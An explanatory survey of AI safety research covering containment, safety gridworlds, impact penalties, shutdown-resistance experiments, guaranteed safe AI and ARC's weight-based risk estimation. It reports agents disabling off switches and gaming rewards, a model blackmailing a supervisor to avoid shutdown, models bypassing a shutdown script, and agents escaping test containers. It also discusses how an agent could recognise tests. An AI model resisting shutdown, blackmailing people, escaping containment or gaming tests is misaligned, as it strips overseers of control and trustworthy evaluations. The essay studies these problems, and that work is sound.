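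His main new theorem concerns a rule by which programs rewrite themselves. If the rule makes some safe programs unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will keep a safe program safe or an unsafe one unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that a system can be permanently certified only once its behaviour has stopped changing, and he no longer considers such a system general.

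This conclusion doesn't follow. For example, let "safe" mean that a program answers every request, and suppose that each program rewrites itself after comparing its answers to requests 0 and 1. If they are the same number, it becomes a program that answers every request with that number plus one. Otherwise it becomes a program that never answers. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, since it turns a safe program, the one that answers each number with itself, into an unsafe one. But a program that starts by answering 1 to everything will then answer 2, 3 and so on, so it changes forever and is provably always safe. The theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but not the possibility of designing a particular program that makes only changes it can prove safe, although Löb's theorem creates difficulties for that.

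Gumbau Mezquita also doubts that one AI could supervise another, because a weaker supervisor would miss some behaviour and an equally capable one would need its own supervisor. But Gumbau Mezquita overlooks that checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. A short, fixed proof checker can verify a claim about a program far more complicated than itself if someone supplies the proof.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues similarly argue from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that perfect alignment is unattainable for any sufficiently expressive AI. They propose letting AI systems with different goals keep one another in check. In ten debates on ethical questions, they found that open models shifted their opinions more than proprietary ones when some participants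 argued provocatively. The debates provide little evidence about their theorem, which covers all possible systems, or about whether rival superintelligences would restrain each other.

### "Neither solvable nor sufficient"

In the November 2026 preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann argues more broadly that human values don't define a single fixed target, that nobody could guarantee that an AI meets such a target even if one existed, and that aligned systems could still cause harm together. He offers no theorem of his own, but supports the second claim, the one relevant to this section, with other people's results. These include the containment proof and a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

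Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that general guarantees are unavailable across open-ended conditions. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable, and that worst-case results don't make every system hard to check. For example, engineers routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems, because those instances are often easier than the worst case.

He expects the objection that approximate alignment would be good enough, and replies that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day. That rate would be tolerable if the failures were bad recipes, but even one successful takeover would be unacceptable. The reply is therefore strongest for superintelligence, where it relies on how bad the worst failure would be rather than on undecidability.

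### Whether solvability should come first

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that researchers in his field normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest resources in it. Research on AI safety assumes that people can control highly capable machines, but he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that they can, even in principle. He concentrates on a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution to this hardest case would also cover the easier ones. He concludes that the problem is unsolvable and that the best we can hope for is safer AI, which he considers inadequate when human survival is at stake.

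Yampolskiy himself quotes one of the best answers to the claim that safe AI is impossible, which comes from Yudkowsky. The claim covers every design that anyone could ever think of, so "it only takes a single counterexample" to refute it. People once said heavier-than-air flight was impossible too. Yudkowsky wants researchers to study the problem in technical detail before declaring it impossible, and Yampolskiy agrees.

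The rule about solvability is also a doubtful description of how research works. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a method of determining whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians did not prove until 1970 that no such method exists, and by then they had solved many particular kinds of equation. Researchers often can't find out whether a problem is solvable without working on it. For the control problem, the first step would be to state it exactly. Yampolskiy defines it as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and nobody can prove that solvable or unsolvable until someone has defined "safely" and "in control".

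Yampolskiy's choice of the hardest case has a similar weakness. A proof that it has no solution would not rule out solutions to easier cases, although a solution to it would cover them too. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he leaves the cases in between for future work.

Yampolskiy's demand for proof is more persuasive for building a superintelligence than for studying how to control one. If a company wants to build a machine that could kill everyone, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence that people can control it. The same demand makes less sense for control research, which may be the only way to get this evidence or to discover that it doesn't exist. A method that reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% would be extremely valuable, but it would fail his test, because he holds that for existential risks "there is no such thing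 as partial safety".

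## Software for containing and testing agents

Some of the evidence that people can control a system has to come from tests, but testing a very capable system may itself be dangerous. FLI's 2015 survey already included containment among its headings. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked what a container must do for people to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and reliably without knowing its motives or abilities. They expected careful research teams to test such a system thoroughly before using it. But if the system is at least as intelligent as a person, some natural goals would give it a reason to tamper with the test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous.

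### Requirements for a container

A container is safe if the system can't do harm from inside it, and reliable if the test results describe the system accurately. It can be one without the other. For example, a system might be unable to affect anything outside its container but able to edit the record of its own score. The test would harm nobody, but the developers might release the system because of a false result.

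Safety and reliability can also conflict. To test whether an agent would run an online shop honestly, testers need customers and payments, either real or convincingly imitated. Real ones give the agent ways to do harm, while poor imitations make it easier for the agent to recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Testers also need to see what the agent does, so some information has to leave the container. Yampolskiy later quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that a simulated world that leaked no information would be "impossible, or at least pointless". By then Yampolskiy had concluded that nobody can contain powerful AI systems.

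Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, approached the subject from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out and records what a system must do. In the theory they start from, engineers know some facts about the system's surroundings (K) and what the people commissioning it want: their goals (G), quality constraints (Q) and preferences (A). The engineers must find a plan P such that K and P together give good reason to expect that G, Q and A will be met. This is weaker than a proof, because new information can overturn it.

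Kaindl and Ferdigg thought that existing theory and practice would most likely be enough for capability control, since engineers can write most of it as constraints, such as "The system affects the outside world only through this channel." This constraint is easy to write, but K has to include the assumption that there are no other channels. Bostrom's example of a processor that emits radio waves shows how easy it is to miss one.

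They were less hopeful about motivation selection. G contains the goals of the people who want the system, and the theory has no place for the system's own goals, which ordinary software doesn't need. A superintelligence might form new goals while running, and engineers would then need a theory that includes these goals and requires them to stay in line with G. Kaindl and Ferdigg called for such a theory but didn't supply one. They also warned that requirements written in formal logic would leave loopholes, because someone still has to connect the symbol for "paperclip" to actual paperclips.

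Companies have not always stated even the easier kind of requirement precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50% for how precisely its policy defined containment measures. The policy detailed the requirements for one security level, but for the level that applied to Anthropic's latest models, it mostly described outcomes and gave examples.

### DeepMind's gridworlds

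*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test environments for learning agents, each on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves one cell at a time and loses a point per step. In many of the grids it earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent learns from this visible *reward*. A separate *performance score*, hidden from the agent, measures what the researchers actually want.

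One grid closely resembles the laundry robot example. The shortest way to the goal passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A detour leads over a button that disables the interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12. The direct route earns 50 − 8 = 42 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29, while the detour always earns 38. The visible reward is therefore much higher on average for an agent that presses the button. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, where the direct route scores higher, at 42 to the detour's 38.

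Leike and colleagues call this a *specification problem*, because the reward and the hidden score differ. In a *robustness problem* they are the same, but something else makes the task hard. The first four rows below are specification problems. The last column shows Leike and colleagues' results from training two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment.

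| Problem | What the grid contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | a button that disables an off switch | A2C used the button; Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | a box that the quickest route pushes into a corner for good | both pushed it there |
| Absent supervisor | a shortcut that costs 30 points only if a supervisor is present | both took it when unsupervised |
| Reward gaming | a boat race that pays for crossing arrows; a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered | both shuttled over the arrows and used the bucket |
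| Self-modification | whisky, worth 5 points, which makes the agent move mostly at random | Rainbow drank it |
| Changed surroundings | a bridge over lava that moves by one cell after training | both averaged below −70 |
| Adversaries | a reward hidden by a friend, an enemy or chance | A2C did nearly as well as possible; Rainbow did poorly against the enemy |
| Safe exploration | an island where water destroys the robot | both learned the route, after entering the water over 100 times |

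Rainbow is an off-policy learner, so its indifference to the off switch is what Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. This indifference required a small change to the program, so that an interrupted agent learned from the move it was forced to make rather than the one it had chosen. Off-policy learning is a disadvantage in the whisky grid, because Rainbow values drinking as if it could walk straight to the goal afterwards, which it can't. A variant that learned from its own behaviour while drunk avoided the whisky. Leike and colleagues didn't test A2C on this grid because it doesn't explore in the way the grid requires.

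The failures on the specification problems were unsurprising, because the agents had no information about the hidden score and no way to guess it. Leike and colleagues accepted that this could seem unfair, but replied that designers of real systems also leave things out of the reward. They wanted general solutions, since it is easy to train an agent to avoid one particular button. They also noted that although such tests can reveal a problem, passing them doesn't prove that an agent has none.

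### Penalties for impact

In the side-effects grid, pushing the box into the corner earns a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35. Going round and pushing it sideways, so that it can be moved back, earns 43 on both. The designers could simply add the missing 10-point penalty to the reward, but in a real house they would have to do the same for every vase and carpet. An *impact penalty* tries to cover all of these at once, and is the formal version of Bostrom's domesticity. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

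R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, b)

Here R_spec is the reward the designers wrote, b is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state s is from b, and λ weights the penalty. A designer still has to choose b and d, and a simple measure of physical difference is inadequate for d.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Their method is called *attainable utility preservation*. The designers supply some auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue, and the agent maximises

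R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty adds up how much the action changes each of these values compared with doing nothing, then divides that sum by the total of the values so that the units don't matter.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals in the side-effects grid, with these values:

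| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push box sideways | Push box into corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in its first position | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent in the top row | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent in the bottom row | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Total change | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Change ÷ 30 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces this by 0.4%, so the quick route is worth about 0.98 and the detour 0.97. They set λ to 0.67. If we count only the penalty for the push, the quick route scores 0.98 − 0.27 = 0.71 and the detour 0.97 − 0.07 = 0.90. The agent therefore takes the detour, even though its reward doesn't penalize corners.

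One of these three goals mentions the box's position, which makes the example easy. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to protect the box. Their explanation is that abilities are correlated, so an irreversible change interferes with many goals, probably including whatever the designers forgot. Their planning agent avoided the side effect in all five small grids they tested, while an ordinary learner failed in three.

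The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would miss this gain, and the version of the agent that used one did disable its switch.

Even the full penalty can fail to catch an agent disabling the switch if the comparison covers only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With the same discount of 0.4% a step, disabling it now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it at the next step, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1. Turner and colleagues' planning agent avoids this error by simulating several steps of doing nothing. The comparison is then between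 staying on and being off, a difference of about 250.

The weight λ must also be chosen carefully. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task, because reaching the goal ends the episode and with it the agent's ability to achieve anything else. If λ is too small, the side effects return. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could lower λ gradually until the agent becomes useful.

Several harder problems concern the baseline. Suppose an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an agent that compares the world with that baseline collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to undo things the agent should undo, such as leaving the front door open on a windy day.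 Lindner and colleagues regard this as unsolved. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the agent is driving on a motorway.

Impact penalties have another problem, which is worse for very capable agents. In a chaotic world, any movement eventually changes the weather, so an agent that could predict this would see a large impact in everything it did. A high λ would keep it from doing anything, but a λ low enough to let it act might not stop it from causing a hurricane. To distinguish a hurricane from a shower, the measure has to include some idea of which changes are bad, which impact penalties were supposed to save designers from specifying.

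### From grids to language models

A2C starts with no prior training and learns one grid. An agent built on a language model has already learned about off switches, supervisors and safety tests from its training text, and people can give it instructions in words. Companies also now release this kind of agent. Researchers therefore have a reason to test it directly, in settings closer to its work. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, for example, recasts five of the grid problems as ordinary office and software jobs, such as moving a database.

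Results from the grids are hard to interpret when language models play them. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the grids as text, with a list of possible moves and no statement of the goal. In the supervisor grid, the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13, a gap that could be mistaken for cheating only when the supervisor was absent. A model that always took the shortcut would show a gap of 15, half of the 30-point punishment, and GPT-5-mini's scores match this almost exactly.

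In the off-switch grid, a version of the Qwen3 model got nearly the highest possible hidden score. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell, marked "I", for an item to collect. It entered the cell, stopped moving, and concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The score accurately reflected what the model did in the grid, but would be a poor predictor of what it would do in a warehouse.

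The problem was partly that nobody had told the models what to do. In the boat race, telling another Qwen3 model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the related model reached without that instruction. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden score.

### Do language models let people stop them?

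*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes two early experiments on shutdown. In one, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that a model can resort to blackmail in a story that gives it a motive and a means, but it doesn't measure how often models would do so elsewhere.

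In the larger experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the script and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs.

Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and none for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that the models should allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

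Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance to shutdown can be difficult to remove in some systems. Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the finding comes from one task in which nothing terrible could happen, and that the persistent resistance came from one model. He also cites a check by DeepMind researchers, in which three models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply, by continuing to call the next task. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable replacement.

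That last result is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive. It fits better with models that had orders to finish the problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. This only partly answers Bostrom, because his argument doesn't require a wish to survive. The stronger evidence against him is that a clear instruction was usually enough to stop the models from resisting, since an agent with a fixed goal of finishing would have no reason to care how clear the instruction was.

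A later study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), reduces the ambiguity about who is giving the order. It took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off partway, and inserted a request to stop. Some requests gave no reason, while others cited an emergency elsewhere, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. The model under test could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the software to check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature. Seven models, six requests, ten cut-off points and 50 recordings from each of three collections made 63,000 tests.

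Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks, where failures were most common. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a false request to stop in a file or database that the model read, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a false request |
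|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Fable 5 looks far less obedient than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini also stopped for most of the false requests. An agent that stops whenever any text tells it to is easy to shut down but also easy to sabotage. A single compliance rate therefore can't distinguish resistance from reasonable suspicion, and much of the resistance recorded in earlier tests without such a check may have been suspicion.

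Suspicion doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of those in the developer sessions came after the software had confirmed the signature. Some models gave unfinished work as the reason. Kimi K3, told that its budget was almost gone and that it should stop, wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. On software repairs, the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 1.2% towards the end of the job, and models more often said that they had nearly finished. The laundry robot, by contrast, leaves its switch alone in the last hour, but it earns something every hour, whereas a half-finished repair is worth very little.

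Other failures look like mistakes. In 18.5% of the failures the researchers classified in developer sessions, the model agreed to stop, asked for no delay, and then chose the action for postponing. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) reports a similar confusion in a different test of compliance, where a small model seemed to disobey because it had lost count of the rounds. Misunderstanding can cause low compliance, just as it can cause a high score like Qwen3's in the off-switch grid.

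Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model stops when someone tells it to, which is only the first of Soares and colleagues' conditions for a shutdown button. For a superintelligence, it is more important to know whether the model would prevent the request from arriving. Their tests on software repairs and command-line tasks couldn't have shown this, because the researchers replayed recordings and never carried out the models' commands. This made the tests safe but left the models nothing to interfere with.

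Testing an agent with working tools gives better evidence but requires a good container. In 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a July disclosure by Anthropic both reported that agents under test had reached outside computer systems. The containers that leading developers used were therefore not good enough for systems they already had, though these failures don't show that a better-built container would fail too.

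## Current programmes to prove or estimate that a system is safe

Better containers would make testing safer, but a test would still cover only the situations that someone tried. Two current programmes aim to cover untested situations as well. *Guaranteed safe AI* seeks a proof that a system won't cause certain kinds of harm, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it will. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to use a neural network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, to estimate what the network will do without running it.

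### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone can't justify much confidence in a dangerous system. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They want AI to follow civil engineering. By their figures, about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of bridges later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

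Their guarantee has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that other people can check. The certificate shows either that the system meets the specification in every case the world model allows, or that the probability of a violation is below some number. Ordinary verification also proves requirements ψ under assumptions φ, but here φ has to cover every effect on the outside world that matters for safety.

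For example, an AI might control the pump for a 100-litre water tank in a house. In the world model, the household draws between 5 and 15 litres every hour, and the pump adds 20 litres in an hour when it is on. The specification is that the tank holds between 10 and 100 litres at the end of every hour. The AI may be a large neural network that nobody understands, and it may decide when to pump by predicting electricity prices.

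With the pump on, the level rises by 5 to 15 litres in an hour, and with the pump off it falls by 5 to 15. The verifier therefore only needs to check that the network always pumps when the level is below 25 and never pumps when it is above 85, and can do this without knowing how the network decides. An hour without pumping that starts at 25 or more ends at 10 or more, and an hour of pumping that starts at 85 or less ends at 100 or less. A tank that starts within the limits therefore ends every hour within them, however long it runs. If nobody can prove that the network follows the two rules, a few lines of code can enforce them by overriding it.

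Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can say how likely each possibility is, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller can only list the possibilities, as with the range of 5 to 15 litres. The verifier then has to cover every possibility on the list. They suggest listing the possible behaviours of people in the same way, and note that a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and readable would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

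A proof about the tank is only as reliable as the model of the household. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour that someone fills a paddling pool and draws more than 15 litres. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 92% over a year (8,760 hours) and 42% over ten years. The real tank would do better, because it is usually nowhere near its limits when someone fills the pool, but the guarantee can't take that into account.

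Each component can be weaker or stronger, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possibilities:

| Component | A weak form | A stronger form | The strongest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | causal models that experts have fully audited | none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | the intuitions of a pool of human judges | hand-written rules for a few limited properties | everything people might want, in all contexts |
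| Verifier | improvised tests | an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | a proof short enough for people to read |

In their view, strong guarantees require a verifier that can at least report how much it has left unchecked after a finite time. An automated search for failures doesn't meet this standard, no matter how many it finds.

### The objection from the world model and the specification

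The tank is a convenient example because almost everything that matters about it can be described in two sentences. But a critic can accept the whole scheme and still doubt that anyone could write the first two components for an AI that advises people or runs a laboratory.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the argument that the world is too complex, or too chaotic, for an accurate enough model. One of their replies is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. That is true, but the guarantee can become so weak that it guarantees nothing. If the household might draw anything from 0 to 100 litres in an hour, no controller can keep the tank within its limits, and the verifier has to reject all of them. Similarly, if a model allows people to do anything, the verifier will have to reject every controller when the specification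 depends on what people do.

Another reply is that the most worrying AI systems are the ones that could carry out complicated plans reliably. If such systems are possible, so are accurate world models.

Verifying that an AI is safe is harder than planning, because a verifier has to rule out every route to harm, whereas a plan needs only one route to work and the AI can correct it along the way. The accurate model that a verifier needs might also exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody can audit.

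Their most general reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right. An engineer can dispute the claim that no household draws more than 15 litres an hour, but an assumption someone made without noticing while choosing test cases is harder to dispute. Writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, though. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss deriving world models from the laws of physics, and concede that even a perfect one would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

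The specification may be even harder to write. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many details of the listener's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Or the developer could define harm by something measurable, such as complaints, but a capable system might then find advice that harms people without making them complain.

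Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them conflict. Such cases would be useful because most people judge a concrete case more easily than a formula. But a system planning a treacherous turn could choose which conflicts to show people.

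The approach is most convincing for narrow specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, computers that provably reject logins without the right credentials, and AI chips with a remote off switch. A proof about the chip would not stop an AI from persuading whoever controls the switch not to use it, but it would rule out the easier ways of getting round the switch.

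### ARIA's changes of plan

David Dalrymple had by then taken the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds but doesn't run. ARIA's programme, *Safeguarded AI*, has £59 million in funding.

 

ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One group of researchers would write the software for models, specifications and proofs, another would do the machine learning, and a third would try out the results in industry. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

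ARIA cut the machine-learning part of the programme first. In June 2025 it invited bids for £18 million to set up a single team, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It called off the selection that autumn, close to the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the money to the software tools.

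ARIA then dropped the second round of industrial demonstrations. These were meant to show a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, and the plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA concluded that this hypothesis had turned out to be false. Dalrymple had also become less hopeful about guarantees. *World running out of time for AI safety* (Storyboard18, January 2026) reported his view that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, and that the realistic course was to control and mitigate the harm.

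Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once used dedicated wires but now cross the internet.

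The original goal was for the gatekeeper to limit what an AI agent could do to the world, while a verified firewall makes one part of the world harder to attack. The firewall falls under what Bostrom calls capability control. It would not change a superintelligence's motives, but it could close some of the routes by which agents under test have reached outside computers. Engineers also know how to write its specification.

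The industrial project that ARIA describes in most detail is about the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes these people described, and picked out the most promising uses for AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test them. This work lays the groundwork for a guarantee but does not provide one, and it gives some idea of how much human labour goes into a world model for one part of one industry. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA was still choosing new projects in November 2026.

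Ammann largely agrees with the critics about where the difficulty lies. As proof search improves, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that help people notice hidden assumptions and awkward cases, and research on how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. Its plans also include monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model. In the house with the water tank, this would be a meter that raises the alarm when someone draws a sixteenth litre. The alarm would come after the assumption had failed, but perhaps before the tank ran low.

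### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC works on trained networks as they are. According to Antena 3, retelling a New York Times report, ARC aims to analyse a model's internals mathematically to estimate the probability of a rare disaster that no test could catch.

A very small network shows why this might be possible. Suppose it has 100 inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a single unit that adds them up with weights of 1 and triggers a dangerous action if the total reaches 60. A tester who runs the network a million times will almost certainly never see the action, and can then be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 3 runs per million.

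The weights show that the total has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so 60 is six standard deviations above the average. The normal curve puts the chance of a total that high at about one in a billion. An exact count gives one in 1.8 billion, so the estimate is off by a factor of about two, but it is far more informative than a million runs.

Larger networks are harder because their units affect one another. Suppose the dangerous action requires two units to fire together, and each fires once in a thousand runs. The natural first guess is to treat them as unrelated and multiply, but the weights may show that this is wrong:

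| What the weights show | Chance that both units fire |
|---|---|
| The units read unrelated inputs | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| They read the same inputs with the same weights | 1 in 1,000 |
| They read the same inputs with opposite weights, and each fires only on a high total | 0 |

A method of this kind would start from the first guess and correct it for every connection it found. Nobody can check every possible connection in a model with trillions of weights, so the method has to find the ones that matter. ARC is betting that it can. If a coin lands on the same side a thousand times in a row, there is almost certainly a reason. ARC similarly expects that when a network does something that would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence, its weights contain an explanation.

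An explanation might exist and still be too hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that someone can give a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. An estimate that missed the backdoor could be wrong by far more than the factor of a thousand in the table. Ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden, but this is an empirical question. Unlike a proof, an estimate does not guarantee that it has missed nothing.

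ARC's approach also needs a modest world model and specification. The assumption that each input is equally likely to be +1 or −1 was a world model, and someone had to specify which action counts as dangerous. If the assumed inputs never include a situation in which people can no longer intervene, the estimate will leave out a treacherous turn.

The great attraction of this approach is that it involves no test that a system could pass by recognising it. Whatever would make the system act against people must already be in its weights. The approach also avoids Turner's objection to his own power-seeking theorem, because it doesn't have to assume that the system maximises reward or anything else.

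The work is at an early stage. Antena 3 reports on Mike Winer, a physicist who joined ARC in 2024 and spent months testing his idea on simplified networks far smaller than any commercial model. When he couldn't prove a conjecture, he asked ChatGPT to state it precisely and then prove or refute it. It replied that the conjecture was plausibly true and returned several pages of unfinished theory. Winer told it to look harder, first for a proof and later for counterexamples. He puts the chance that people lose control of powerful AI within five years at about 50%, and the chance that ARC helps to prevent a catastrophe at 1%. He thinks a 1% chance of saving humanity is worth more than almost anything else a mathematician could do.

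The November 2026 lectures by Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, explain why such a long shot might be worth pursuing. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, current training produces models that pursue high scores, and penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If so, a check that doesn't depend on behaviour would be very valuable. The host, Rob Wiblin, introduces ARC's research as "a theoretical backup plan" in case today's methods fail completely. Christiano calls the existing fixes promising but partial. For the next few years he looks mainly to transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and he thinks developers may need to slow down or stop.

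### What cheap proofs change

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified in a joint declaration that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

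No human yet fully understands the proof, the mathematician James Maynard says in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate depends instead on Lean's *kernel*, a small piece of code that checks each step against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. There are also formal proofs that two of the checkers can't accept an incorrect proof. The mathematicians ran the checks on an inert copy as well, in case the original files contained malicious code. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports from Andrew Sutherland's log that all 175,187 modules compiled and several independent checkers accepted the whole proof, though another run with Lean's standard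 kernel was still under way on 22 November.

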